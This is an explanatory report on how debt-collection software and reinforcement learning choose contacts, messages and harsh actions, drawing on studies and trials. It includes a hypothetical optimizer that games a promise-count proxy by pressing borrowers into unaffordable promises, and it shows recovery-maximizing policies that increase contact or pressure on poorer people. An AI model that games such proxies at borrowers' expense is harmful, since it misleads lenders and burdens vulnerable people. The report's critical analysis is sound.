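# Debt-collection algorithms that maximize recovery at borrowers' expense

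## What does a debt collector do, and how is success measured?

Debt collectors try to get borrowers to pay overdue debts. Lenders collect some debts with their own staff, pass some to outside agencies, and sell some to companies that collect for their own profit. Software now makes many of the routine decisions about which late borrowers to contact, when, through which channel, and what to demand. Firms usually score this software on the money it recovers or the promises of payment it obtains. Neither score includes how the pressure or the payment affects the borrower, so a system can score well even when the people it contacts end up worse off.

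Estimates of how many people have debts in collection depend on the definition and the date. In the United States, 4.9% of consumers with a credit report had a third-party collection account on it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026). Such an account appears when a creditor sends an unpaid debt to an outside collector. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 26% of US adults with a credit record in 2022, from the Urban Institute, a research organization. The institute also counts debts that the original lender has written off but is still trying to collect, according to *Debt in America* (Braga, McKernan and colleagues, 2025). In addition, most medical collections disappeared from credit reports between March 2022 and June 2023. The gap between 26% and 4.9% is therefore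 poor evidence that fewer people now fall behind on their debts.

Both figures also leave out most people who are only a few months behind. In the Urban Institute's data, a credit card account counts as in collections only once it is 180 days past due, but collection calls start long before that. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Auriemma, 20% of cardholders had heard from a collections department at least once.

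### From a missed payment to court

When a borrower who owes $4,000 on a credit card misses a monthly payment, the first contact is likely to be mild. The large Chinese online lender that Choi and colleagues studied sends only text messages and app notifications on the first day a payment is late, and starts calling on the second.

For the next few months the lender's own staff do much of the work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, surveyed eight large card issuers for its report to Congress, *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025). All eight did some early collection in-house. Some also used outside collectors who work under the lender's name, and more than half used third-party agencies, which collect in their own name. In-house callers at the Chinese lender earn a fixed salary plus performance pay that depends on how much they collect from their assigned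 borrowers.

The lender can also offer easier terms at this stage. Every issuer in the CFPB survey ran long-term hardship programs, which generally require the borrower to repay within 60 months and may offer much lower interest, no fees and a smaller monthly payment. Most issuers do not let outside agencies enroll borrowers in these programs, so a borrower whose account moves to an agency may be talking to someone who cannot offer the most useful form of help.

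At 180 days the lender charges off the card debt, meaning it books the balance as a loss. The borrower still owes the money. The eight issuers charged off about $61 billion in 2024, 39% more than the year before.

Much of this debt goes to agencies, though some lenders send it sooner. The Chinese lender outsources around 60% of overdue debts between days 26 and 59, and nearly all from day 85. Agencies typically work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever they collect, and part of that fee goes to the individual collector. The CFPB's *Study of third-party debt collection operations* (2016), which drew on a 2015 survey of 58 firms, found that new collectors generally earned $10 to $11 an hour plus incentive pay. One firm put the usual commission at 25% of the contingency fees a collector brought in above a threshold. If the agency's fee were 20%, a $500 payment from our borrower would earn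 the agency $100, of which a collector already past the threshold would get $25.

Large clients in the 2015 survey commonly left accounts with one agency for six to twelve months, then recalled them and either placed them with another agency or sold them. An agency on those terms has little to gain from a payment plan that doesn't pay off until the second year.

Commission is one reason to expect more pressure at this stage, and reputation may be another. Fedaseyeu and Hunt (2015) argue in *The Economics of Debt Collection* that creditors outsource partly to protect their own reputations, and in their model, agencies collect more harshly under certain conditions. A revised version of the paper (Fedaseyeu and Hunt, 2018) describes the model as consistent with evidence that third-party collectors use harsher practices than original creditors. The model offers an explanation for the difference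 but does not measure its size.

If the agencies fail, the lender may sell the debt. Fewer than half of the card issuers in the CFPB's recent survey sold debt in 2023 and 2024. The average price in 2024 was 11% of the balance, down from 16% two years earlier. At that price, a buyer would pay $440 for our borrower's $4,000 debt and profit from whatever it collected beyond that and its costs. Debts that had already been through at least two rounds of collection sold for 9%. Debts whose borrowers had told collectors to stop contacting them sold for 11%, a higher price that the CFPB links to the prospect of recovering the money through lawsuits.

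A lender, a debt buyer or an agency acting for a client can take the borrower to court. Most agencies interviewed for the 2016 study would sue only over balances above roughly $500 to $1,000, and they also considered whether the borrower had a job or substantial assets. A judgment lets the creditor take part of the borrower's wages, take money from a bank account or place a claim on property. Among card issuers that kept track, more than 72% of judgments were default judgments, which a court enters when the defendant does not answer or appear. Issuers recovered 37% of the balance within 57 months of a default judgment, compared with 58% when the borrower had taken part in the case. The CFPB attributes the difference to taking part, although people who answer a lawsuit may also have more money.

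Lenders stop pursuing some balances they consider unlikely to be repaid. Among issuers that sold debt, these balances made up 42% of the charged-off total.

### What software decides

Most collection firms use a collection management system, a database that holds each account and logs every call, conversation and payment. Firms connect other tools to it, such as dialers that place calls automatically and pass answered ones to an available employee. This software makes or informs a few kinds of decisions.

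Debt collectors often use predictions to decide whom to contact. *Towards a Data-Driven Debt Collection Strategy* (Sancarlos, Bahilo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built for a debt collection company that estimates, at the start of each week, the chance that each debtor will pay within seven days. The company might call debtors with high scores less and concentrate on harder cases. It could also use the estimates to choose whom to sue. The company kept how it actually responds to the scores confidential, and such secrecy is common enough in this business to make outside study difficult.

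For debts two to ten days late, the Chinese lender's system calls borrowers in three short, fixed blocks, in the morning, afternoon and early evening. The choice of channel depends partly on what the borrower has agreed to. In 2024, the card issuers in the CFPB survey could email 88.6% of late accounts and text 58.8%.

Software can also choose what to say to borrowers and what payment terms to offer. In 2018, the Chinese lender introduced automated callers that sort a borrower's reply into one of seven categories and answer accordingly. They usually ask for payment within two hours, and a borrower who asks for longer gets until the end of the day at most.

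People still make many of these choices. Outside the automatic blocks, the lender's human callers choose whom to call from the day's list, and managers write the rules that the software follows. Together, these choices make up a contact policy, the rule that determines the next call, message or pause based on what a firm knows about a borrower.

### What collectors count

Firms judge a contact policy, and the staff who carry it out, by a handful of measures.

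| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out about the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Share of the overdue amount collected within a stated period | Where the money came from, and whether the borrower owed it |
| Promises to pay | Recorded statements that the borrower will pay a given sum by a given date | Whether the borrower can afford it, or agreed only to end the call |
| Promises kept | Share of promises that the borrower fulfils on time | What the borrower went without in order to pay |
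| Right-party contact | Phone conversations with the person the collector believes owes the debt | Unanswered calls, calls that reach relatives, and whether the conversation helped |
| Amount collected per call | Money collected divided by calls made | The burden of each call, and whether the borrower would have paid without it |

The recovery rate can be measured in several ways, with very different results. Before charge-off, the CFPB uses a liquidation rate, which divides payments during a quarter on accounts that were late at its start by the full balances of those accounts. This rate averaged 16% in 2024. In the same year, 47.6% of late balances were "cured", meaning the account was back to zero days past due by the end of the quarter. The cure rate is higher largely because a borrower can cure an account by paying the missed installments without clearing the whole balance. After charge-off,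 the recovery rate depends heavily on the period measured. Of the debt they charged off in late 2020, issuers recovered 8.8% within a year and about 19% within 51 months.

Choi and colleagues use a finer version of this measure to compare callers. They add up what each borrower pays toward the missed installment, discount later payments at 24% a year, and divide by the amount originally overdue. Late fees count as money collected, so the result can exceed 1, and a fee that makes the borrower poorer raises the caller's measured productivity.

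None of these versions distinguishes between a payment out of spare income and one that creates a new debt. The Chinese lender's automated caller may suggest that a borrower who is short of cash borrow from family or friends. If the borrower does so, the lender records a full recovery, but the borrower now owes the same amount to someone else.

A recovery rate also does not show whether the debt was valid. When someone pays a mistaken claim to make the calls stop, the money raises the rate just as a valid payment would. The most common issue in the debt collection complaints that the CFPB (2025) handled in 2024 was an attempt to collect money the person said they did not owe. Of those who complained about this, 60% said the debt was not theirs and 28% blamed identity theft. These are consumers' own accounts, and people who complain are not a random sample of people in collection, so the figures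 do not measure how often collectors pursue the wrong person.

The definition of right-party contact has a similar weakness, since it depends on who the collector *believes* is responsible for the debt. The measure also has a legitimate use, because a collector cannot explain a hardship program to someone who never picks up, and a firm that reaches the right person early has less reason to keep calling.

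### When the measure becomes the target

An optimizer is software that picks the actions it predicts will score highest on a stated measure, called its objective. A lender wants collection to bring in money that stays paid, at reasonable cost, from customers who may borrow again. That is hard to put into a single number, so the objective is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the lender wants. A proxy can rise without the lender getting more of what it wants. Gaming a proxy means raising the score in ways that don't serve its purpose, whether or not anyone intends it.

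At the lender that Choi and colleagues studied, a caller normally loses an unpaid case at the end of the day. A caller who records a promise to pay keeps the case for one more day, and gets the credit if the borrower pays within the promised time. This gives callers a reason to record promises that borrowers never made. The company therefore uses AI to look for false records, has human examiners check them, and deducts 300 yuan from the caller's salary for each one, about 6% of an average month's pay.

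Software can produce a result similar to that of a caller who knowingly invents promises, but without deception. Suppose an optimizer's objective is to maximize the number of promises recorded, and it tries two scripts on 100 borrowers each. The first is patient and yields 30 promises, of which borrowers keep 24. The second presses for an answer and yields 45, of which borrowers keep 20. The optimizer will choose the second script because it yields more promises, even though less money comes in and more people have agreed to payments they could not make.

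This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The lender's check for false labels would not catch the problem, because all 45 borrowers did say yes.

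## How does software decide whom to contact, when and how?

Collectors rarely settle an account with one decision. A reminder on Monday affects whether a call on Thursday is worth making, and a part payment on Friday changes the plan. Collection software therefore has to score whole sequences of contacts. The usual mathematical tool is the Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance.

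### Collection as a sequence of choices

The description starts with a *state*, which is what the firm knows about an account at a given moment. *Where's my money?*, a 2018 talk by Van de Geer, Wang and Bhulai about scheduling calls for a Dutch collection agency, gives an example state made up of the number of calls so far, the amount outstanding and the days since the debt arrived. The firm then takes an *action*, such as a call, a letter or a pause, and the account moves to a new state. This *transition* is uncertain because the same call may lead one borrower to pay and another to hang up. In the Dutch example, the agency calls about a $100 debt on day 2, and by day 3 the balance is zero.

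After each step the software records a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. A *discount factor* slightly below 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later, so $100 next year counts for less than $100 today.

A contact policy assigns an action to every state. The software compares actions by estimating the value of each one, which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state likely to follow. A letter that brings in nothing that day can therefore score well if it makes next week's call more likely to succeed.

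The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so practical systems use richer states than the Dutch example. *Debtor level collection operations using Bayesian dynamic programming* (So, Mues and colleagues, 2019) presents a model whose state includes how many payments a borrower has made under the current action and how long the collector has been trying it. But the policy can only reflect recorded facts. If the firm's database has no field for job loss, the software will treat a borrower who has lost a job like anyone else with the same balance and payment history.

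### What the reward counts

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy using the rewards that follow its actions. What the software learns depends on how its developers wrote the reward. Mark, Chehrazi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal recovery of unsecured debt via interpretable reinforcement learning*, give theirs in full. In a step in which the borrower makes a payment, it is

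reward = γ × z × w − c × a

Here w is the balance the borrower owes and z is the fraction of it the borrower pays, so the payment is z × w dollars. The discount factor γ (gamma) applies once because the payment arrives at the end of the step. The collector's effort is a, and each unit of effort costs c. If no payment arrives, the reward is −c × a. The software searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by γ again for every step that passes.

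Mark and colleagues set c at $1 and γ at 0.9925 in their simulations. Suppose a borrower owes $200 and pays $50 after the collector has spent two units of effort. The reward is 0.9925 × $50 − $2, or about $47.60. If the borrower pays nothing, the reward is −$2.

The formula applies a discount factor of 0.9925 at each step of the simulation, or about every four and a half days, so a dollar that arrives a year later counts as about 55 cents. That is a much steeper discount than the 24% a year that Choi and colleagues used to compare callers at the Chinese lender. The steeper the discount, the less an optimizer gains from a slow repayment plan that the borrower can afford.

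The formula counts only the collector's money. If the effort is a phone call, c covers the caller's time but not the borrower's, and a payment counts the same wherever the borrower got the money. This is normal in the field. A collection policy typically aims to maximize the recovery rate, "other potential considerations aside", according to So and colleagues. Developers could also subtract an amount for estimated harm to the borrower, but the formula of Mark and colleagues does not.

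### How the model represents a borrower

Mark and colleagues assume that a borrower is always in one of two hidden conditions, high or low. Borrowers in both conditions pay part of the debt at random times, but those in the high condition do so more often. Collection effort can move a borrower toward the high condition.

The collector cannot observe the condition, so it estimates how often payments should arrive, a rate called the repayment intensity. Each payment raises the estimate, and larger payments raise it more. The estimate falls gradually when no payments arrive. The collector's efforts also raise it, but about half of that increase is gone after three months.

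The simulation's settings show how this turns into decisions. If the intensity is 0.5 payments per quarter, one unit of effort costs $1 and raises the chance of a payment in one step from 2.5% to 7.5%. The average payment is 55% of the balance, so for someone who owes $200, the extra five percentage points bring in about $5.50 on average in the first step. For someone who owes $10, they bring in about 28 cents, so the effort's fading effect on later steps has to bring in the rest of the $1 cost.

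*Dynamic Credit-Collections Optimization* (Chehrazi, Glynn and Weber, 2019) solves a closely related problem mathematically. In its solution, each balance has a threshold, and the collector acts when the repayment intensity falls below it. The threshold rises with the balance, so a borrower who owes more hears from the collector sooner. Larger balances also justify more forceful steps in this model, such as threatening a lawsuit. After a payment, the collector eases off until the intensity drifts down to the new, lower threshold. The collector stops when the balance is so small that further effort would cost more than it brought in.

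A policy like this spares some borrowers, but only because contacting them would not be profitable. It leaves people alone for a while after they make a payment and gives up on small debts. In simulations by Mark and colleagues, the learned policy brought in up to 23% more than making no effort. That comparison does not show how the policy would perform against an ordinary collections department.

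Both models treat the borrower only as a source of payments. Chehrazi and colleagues say that they do not explicitly model the debtor's own trade-off between consumption, repayment and bankruptcy. The parameters in both models distinguish willingness to pay, indicated by frequent payments, from ability to pay, indicated by large ones. But these feed into a single estimate, and a low estimate triggers more collection effort whether the borrower is unwilling or unable to pay.

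Mark and colleagues added one requirement unrelated to revenue, so that a manager or a court could understand why one borrower received more pressure than another. They penalized policies that increased effort when repayment became more likely, or reduced it when the balance was higher. With the penalty, all 50 training runs produced policies at least 99% consistent with these two rules, whereas only 11 of 50 reached 95% without it. The policies collected practically the same amount either way. This shows that adding a requirement need not reduce what a firm collects, though a consistent policy can still be harsh.

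### Whom to call first

Most firms cannot call everyone every day, so they need a ranking. One option is to rank debtors by how likely they are to pay, using a score like the weekly one that Sancarlos and colleagues built. Such a score predicts what a debtor will do, which is different from what a call would change. The marginal value of a call is the extra money a firm can expect if it calls, compared with not calling. These invented numbers show the difference:

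| Debtor | Amount owed | Chance of paying without a call | Chance of paying with a call | Marginal value of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 | 90% | 92% | €10 |
| B | €200 | 30% | 42% | €24 |
| C | €1,000 | 10% | 13% | €30 |

A firm that ranks by likelihood calls A first, and most of what it then collects would have been paid without the call. Ranking by marginal value puts C first, then B, then A. Van de Geer and colleagues recommend the second method and describe calling someone who was going to pay anyway as wasted effort.

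One system was trained on the records of 80,138 people who owed money to a single Dutch insurance company. For each of the first 50 days after the agency receives a debt, a separate model predicts whether the debtor will pay in full before legal action begins. The software then calculates how much one more call would change that prediction and ranks people by the difference. In a small randomized trial, this method led to fewer calls than the agency's fixed rules.

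Ranking borrowers by marginal value can subject people with large debts and little money to many calls that achieve nothing. If a firm calls 100 people like C, 13 will pay, but 10 of them would have paid without the call, so the firm makes about 33 calls for each additional person who pays. It needs only about eight for people like B, yet C comes first because C owes more. The ranking does spare A a call that would probably have changed nothing.

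### Learning from past records

Software needs data about calls to estimate the effect of a call. Testing policies on real borrowers is slow, and mistakes can be expensive, so developers often train the software on records of what collectors did in the past, a method called offline reinforcement learning.

Each record contains a state, the action someone took, the money that followed and the next state. The software goes through the records many times. On the first pass, it estimates the immediate reward of each action in each kind of state. On the second, it adds the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, using the estimates from the first pass. Each later pass extends the estimates one step further into the future.

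Several banks have tried reinforcement learning. *A reinforcement learning based collection approach* (2023) describes an offline system for choosing which bank customers to phone under a daily limit, in place of rules based on risk segment and days late. At the Bank of Shanghai, a system trained on past credit card cases improved the recovery rate by at least 6% in live tests, according to *Adversarial conservative alternating Q-learning* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025) reports on a system that instead sets the discounts a large financial institution offers to debtors.

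Records are a poor guide to actions that collectors seldom took. Suppose they called only four borrowers seven times in a week, and three of them happened to pay. The estimated success rate for seven calls a week would be 75%, and software that looks for the highest estimate will tend to choose flukes like this. Conservative Q-learning reduces the problem by lowering the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. In *Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning*, this method performed about as well overall as the existing rules, while standard Q-learning generally did worse than the rules. The reward in that study also included the profit a firm loses when a customer leaves, which could discourage some heavy-handed contact, but only with customers the firm wants to keep.

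Another problem arises when collectors have acted on information that they did not record. In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulator of a million loans, in which they could run each policy separately to measure its true value. In some runs, borrowers with hidden payment problems were more likely to receive a home visit. Visits then looked less effective in the records than they were, because they went to people who were unlikely to pay anyway. Standard methods undervalued a policy of home visits by about a fifth. Several of these methods agreed closely while making the same error, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

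The bias could also run the other way. If the human callers at the Chinese lender favor people who sound ready to pay, calls will look more effective in the records than they are. Software trained on those records may then recommend too many calls.

Choosing some actions at random helps because hidden information then cannot influence which action each borrower receives. When the simulated firm randomized 8% of its decisions, estimates based on those decisions alone did not show the large error. However, fewer than 1,500 of the roughly 59,000 random decisions in each run matched any one policy under test, and the margins of error were about three times as wide.

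Prado and colleagues also found that the best policy depended on the scoring method. Home visits ranked last of four policies when the researchers valued each recovered debt at the discount the firm had offered at the start, but first when they counted the cash that simulated borrowers paid. Neither score included the cost of the visits or the welfare of the people visited. The simulator does not represent any real lender's loans, so these results show how an evaluation can go wrong but not how often.

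### Choosing the message, the hour and the channel

Firms can test messages more easily than whole contact policies because they send many messages and see the response within days. Suppose a collector emails 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers at 8 a.m. and another 1,000 at 6 p.m. If 40 people in the morning group and 52 in the evening group pay within two days, the evening looks better, but a gap that small could be luck. A more elaborate system keeps testing, sending most emails at the leading hour and a few at other hours in case the pattern changes. It can also make a separate prediction for each person.

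*Improving collections strategy by 30% with machine learning* (2024) describes the system used by InDebted, a collection company. The company records when a person opens an email, how long they read it and whether they click on the payment link. Its models then choose the next message from thousands written by people and an AI copywriter, and choose the day, hour and channel for sending it. InDebted claims that better timing raises payments from emails by up to 20%, but this is a marketing figure, and the company does not explain what it compared.

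Software can also use reinforcement learning to choose the channel. In *PulseRL*, Melo, Martins and colleagues choose digital marketing channels with conservative Q-learning, a method that others have applied to collection.

Some vendors use bank data to decide when to contact borrowers. Belvo's *Improve debt collection processes & automate payment recovery* advertises a service that checks a borrower's balance and the timing of their income, and makes contact when money is available. This could spare people reminders when they cannot pay. But money in an account on payday may already be needed for rent or food, and a collector who always makes contact then may be paid before the landlord. Belvo says the service contacts people only when they have a "genuine capacity to pay", but a bank balance alone cannot establish that.

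Message tests are similarly limited because they record whether people paid but not why. A subject line that frightens people into paying can therefore beat one that tells them about a hardship program.

### The limits in New York's tax collection system

One of the best-documented early systems collected taxes. The New York State tax department developed it with IBM and began using it in December 2009. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the design, and *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports the results. The developers typically trained the system on about a million records, each with around 200 features describing a taxpayer. The reward was mainly the dollars collected.

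New York law made it useful for the system to look ahead, because the state must file a warrant, a formal claim against the taxpayer, before it can levy a bank account, meaning take money from it. Suppose a phone call would bring in $50 this week, while a warrant would bring in nothing itself but would allow a $200 levy next month. If the software's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts results, is one week, it chooses the call. If the horizon is two months, it chooses the warrant, so a longer horizon does not by itself make a policy gentler.

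The developers also set constraints, limits that the software could not exceed whatever the gain. Some were based on staff time. In Abe and colleagues' examples, the call center had 225 hours available per day and each call took 0.14 hours, or a little over eight minutes. Staff could therefore make about 1,600 calls a day if they did nothing else, fewer than the separate cap of 2,000. Other caps applied to letters, warrants, levies and home visits. These limits were meant to match the work to the department's staff, but they also restricted how often the department contacted taxpayers.

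About 300 further rules came from law and department policy. One barred letters to invalid addresses, which mainly saved postage. Others protected taxpayers more directly by preventing the system from recommending a levy without a warrant or sending a letter to someone with an active promise to pay. None of the sample rules in the two papers depends on whether the taxpayer could afford the payment.

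In 2010, the system's first full year, revenue from overdue taxes rose by $83 million, or 8%, compared with typical increases of 2% to 4%. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, and the average warrant brought in 22% more. Miller and colleagues credit the system, noting that the department was short of staff and had expected a weaker year. But they compared one year with the next and had no holdout group, a set of taxpayers randomly kept on the old rules, so other changes may explain part of the increase. The figures also leave out calls and letters. Still, the results suggest that software designed to maximize revenue can use harsh measures less often when it targets them better.

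### When another call costs almost nothing

New York's call center could make only as many calls as its staff had time for. Automated calls and messages largely remove that limit. Suppose a collector can choose among four ways of treating a borrower, with the expected payments shown below. The numbers are invented, and the email costs nothing.

| Contact policy | Money collected | Left over if each call costs €1 | Left over if each call costs €0.05 |
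|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| One email | €32 | €32 | €32 |
| Three calls | €38 | €35 | €37.85 |
| Seven calls | €40 | €33 | €39.65 |

The firm does best with three calls when each costs €1 and with seven when each costs 5 cents. The last four calls together bring in only €2, so they become worthwhile once a call costs less than 50 cents. Only c, the cost of effort, has changed, while the borrower's response to calls and the reward formula have stayed the same. At 5 cents per call, the firm gains €1.80 by making seven calls instead of three, and the borrower receives more than twice as many calls.

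Cheap calls also weaken the effect of ranking. If a firm has time for one call, it will call C and leave A and B alone. If each call costs 5 cents, it will call all three, including A, who was 90% likely to pay anyway. It will keep calling each of them as long as it expects another call to bring in more than 5 cents. Small debts become worth pursuing too, because in the model of Chehrazi and colleagues the balance at which collection stops depends on the cost of effort. InDebted advertises the lack of a capacity limit, telling clients they can "scale recoveries with no limit".

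Lower costs do not always lead to more contact. People who receive too many calls may block the number or complain, and if that reduces payments, an optimizer with good data will stop earlier. Similarly, email providers may filter out senders whose messages people often report as spam, and InDebted says it limits how often it writes partly for this reason. Legal limits on calls can also constrain the optimizer.

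Without such checks, the decision to call again depends on whether the next call will bring in more than 5 cents. Few firms could measure an effect that small. In simulations by Prado and colleagues, the estimated value of a policy was typically uncertain by tens of dollars per decision, even with a million loans.

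## Do optimized schedules contact people more or less?

In two randomized Dutch trials that counted calls, borrowers whose calls were chosen by software received fewer of them and repaid more. People made the calls, so each one took time that the agency could have spent on another borrower. When calls are cheap, maximizing recovery can favor more contact. Both trials report averages, which can hide heavier contact with some borrowers.

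### Two trials in the Netherlands

Van de Geer and colleagues tested their software in early 2018 at a collection agency that handles about 250,000 cases a year. The agency normally sent increasingly urgent letters over the first four weeks. Its basic phone rule was to call all debtors regularly, according to Amsterdam Business School's *Machine learning may help managers to make better decisions* (2019). The researchers randomly assigned 921 new debtors either to the agency's fixed rules or to the software, which ranked them by the marginal value of a call.

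| | Fixed rules | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Debtors | 466 | 455 |
| Calls made | 1,355 | 1,064 |
| Calls per debtor | 2.91 | 2.34 |
| Recovery rate | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| Debtors who paid in full | 275 (59.0%) | 285 (62.6%) |
| Average days until recovery | 22.16 | 20.27 |
| Amount collected per call | €31.80 | €46.30 |

Debtors in the software's group received about 20% fewer calls on average. Wang, one of the researchers, told Amsterdam Business School that the agency had been calling people too early. Someone who will pay after the first letter does not need a call in the first week. But the ranking only sets the order of calls, so the size of the drop also depends on how far down the list the agency went each day.

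The evidence on repayment is weaker than the eight-point gap in recovery rates suggests. Under the fixed rules, 59.0% of debtors paid in full but the recovery rate was only 57.0%, so the rate probably gives more weight to people who owe more. A few large debts could then account for much of the gap. The share of people who paid in full was 3.6 percentage points higher with the software, but the margin of error was about six points, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial better supports the more modest conclusion that the agency could make a fifth fewer calls without any sign of collecting less.

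*Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) reports a much larger trial, run by a Dutch agency from June 2020 to January 2021. Human collection officers decided when to call 3,885 borrowers, and an algorithm decided for another 3,954. The algorithm's group received fewer calls and repaid more. The same team of callers phoned both groups, so phone manner is unlikely to explain the results. This was a harder test than the 2018 trial because the officers could use their judgment about each case.

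Zhou's registration of the trial gives the direction of both effects but not their size. Zhou registered the trial more than three years after it ended, so the registration did not commit anyone in advance to an outcome or analysis. The two trials are also not fully independent, because Wang worked on both.

The later algorithm also used collectors' case notes, a step van de Geer and colleagues had planned to take next. According to Zhou, the notes helped predict who would repay and helped explain what motivated or prevented repayment. In a commentary on the paper in *Law Review (Economics)*, Boltz (2024) highlights a finding that discussing the consequences of non-repayment had little effect on whether people repaid. This may be a reason to stop discussing them, but if collectors mostly raise the consequences with people who are refusing to pay, the discussions could look less effective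 in the notes than they are.

Notes can supply facts about hardship that a database of balances and payments lacks, but the algorithm may not use them to the borrower's advantage. Given a note that a borrower has lost a job, software that maximizes repayment could leave them alone for a month or call on the day their benefits arrive.

### Harsh actions in microloan records

Optimization can also change how harsh the contact is. In *When Less Is More?*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied small loans whose collectors usually follow a strict sequence of "harsh" actions, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about the missed payments. They looked for better policies by applying deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, to detailed records of past cases.

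The researchers optimized collection in two ways. One treated each installment separately, and the resulting policy used 49% fewer harsh actions than collectors had. The other treated the loan as a whole and cut harsh actions by 60%. It also generally recovered more money than the first policy or other common strategies.

The policy with the larger cut was not gentler throughout. It took very few actions early in the loan but became harsher toward the end, whereas the per-installment policy generally avoided harsh actions. These invented counts match the two overall reductions and show how that can happen:

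| Policy | Harsh actions, early installments | Harsh actions, late installments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors' usual sequence | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Optimized per installment | 50 | 52 | 102 |
| Optimized per loan | 10 | 70 | 80 |

In this example, someone who misses a late installment is better off under the policy with the smaller overall cut. This may be because a lender that alienates a borrower who has just missed the second of twelve payments puts the ten remaining payments at risk. By the last payment, the lender has much less to lose. If so, a longer horizon would protect borrowers only while they still owe future installments.

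The 49% and 60% reductions were simulated from past data, so they are estimates of what the learned policies would do, not observed results. An earlier version of the study, *Personalizing Debt Collections* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), reports 63% fewer collection actions and an 8% improvement in the recovery rate. According to its abstract, a field experiment helped validate the algorithm's economic value, but the abstract gives no separate figures for that experiment. The case for milder collection of these loans therefore depends mainly on how well the past data show the effects of harsh actions.

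### Why restraint can pay

When a firm can make only a limited number of calls, calling one borrower means giving up money it could have collected by calling another. A firm that ranks borrowers by how much a call would add to the amount it collects therefore avoids calling people who would probably pay anyway.

Limited calling capacity changes who gets called but need not reduce the total number of calls. *A reinforcement learning based collection approach*, a study from Koç University in Turkey, tested software at a bank with a daily limit on calls. The software's reward was based on call costs and the number of days a payment was late. It did better than the bank's rules in live tests, but the abstract gives no call counts. If the bank used its full capacity under both methods, it made the same number of calls to a different set of people.

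The same may be true across the whole agency in the 2018 trial. At the old rate, the software's group would have received about 1,320 calls instead of 1,064. The agency could use the time saved on those roughly 260 calls to phone other debtors. In their earlier paper, Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a platform with limited resources can then pursue more late loans. Calls per borrower can therefore fall in a trial even if the firm as a whole makes as many calls as before.

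Restraint can also increase recovery, because pressure makes some people less willing to repay. In *Tit for Tat?*, Liao, Wang and Zhou (2019) studied lenders' use of borrowers' personal contact data, without permission, to collect loans. They estimated that the practice increased the default rate by 51%, using as a comparison group borrowers who had escaped it only because the collectors had too much work. This was a fairer test than a simple comparison, in which the practice seemed to reduce the default rate by 35%.

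An optimizer trained on the raw records could have made the first mistake and learned to use the contact data more often. Prado and colleagues found the opposite bias in their simulated home visits. Yang and colleagues' records may contain either kind of error. If those records made harsh actions look more effective than they were, as the simple comparison did in the study by Liao and colleagues, the financial case for restraint is stronger than the learned policies suggest.

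A closely related paper, *Angry Borrowers* (2021), interprets the higher default rate as retaliation by borrowers the lender had angered. The effect was concentrated in the period when the practice was new and borrowers probably didn't expect it. If borrowers stop retaliating once they expect such treatment, the lender loses its financial reason to avoid it, even though it intrudes on their privacy just as much.

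Limited calling capacity is no more reliable as a protection, because automation can remove the limit. Borrowers at the Chinese lender with automated dialing received an average of five calls a day, according to *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study of the lender's automated callers. That is about twice as many calls in one day as the average debtor in the software's group received in the entire 2018 Dutch trial. The Chinese lender's basic schedule follows fixed rules, so this is not evidence of what an optimizer would do there. But it does show how much more often borrowers can be called when dialing is cheap than they were in the Dutch trial.

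### Fewer calls on average, more for some

The average number of calls per person can fall while some people receive far more. Suppose an agency calls each of 100 debtors three times, making 300 calls. If software instead calls 60 of them once, 30 twice and 10 twelve times, the total is 240. The average falls by 20%, about as much as in the 2018 trial, but ten people receive four times as many calls as before.

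Van de Geer and colleagues report that the software generally shifted effort toward "difficult" debtors. It called people more often if they had been in collection for a long time, had not been called recently, had answered the phone before or had contacted the agency themselves. The paper does not report how many calls the most-contacted debtors received.

Some of this may be good for debtors. Favoring people who have not had a recent call spreads calls out, which is probably easier to live with than several in a row. Someone who has been in collection for weeks may also need a conversation more than someone who has just forgotten a bill, because callers can arrange payment plans and deferrals. The preference for people who have answered before is more troubling. It makes sense for the agency, since unanswered calls achieve little, but it means that people who cooperate with a collector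 can get more calls than people who ignore one.

The New York tax system shows a similar pattern with a more serious action. Warrants fell by 9% overall, but Miller and colleagues give an example of a group of taxpayers who had paid no more than a certain amount of tax the year before, had at least one source of funds on record and had made at most one payment since the department's last action. The software assigned a warrant to 5,103 of them (97%) and no action to the other 152.

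The department wanted to treat taxpayers differently depending on their records. Under the old process, every case began with a phone call and, if unresolved, moved on to a warrant and then a levy. Miller and colleagues considered this unfair as well as inefficient. They thought a first-time offender with a good payment record deserved extra attempts at contact before any enforcement, and they doubted that a phone call would persuade someone who was repeatedly late. The software also sent cases to field offices sooner, and revenue from field operations rose by $32 million, or 12%, in 2010. A fall in warrants can therefore coincide with faster and firmer treatment of some taxpayers.

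In the microloan study, the benefits of restraint went mainly to people who were better off. Yang and colleagues recommend one of their two optimized policies for borrowers with good socio-economic backgrounds, depending on whether the missed installment comes early or late in the loan. For everyone else, they found the original, intense strategy more effective at collecting. *Angry Borrowers* offers a possible explanation, since it found that people with better credit reacted more strongly to having their contacts involved. A lender that responds only to its own losses will go easiest on the people whose reactions to harsh treatment are most likely to cost it money. People with less money may suffer as much or more from the same treatment, but such a lender has no reason to spare them unless their suffering reduces repayment.

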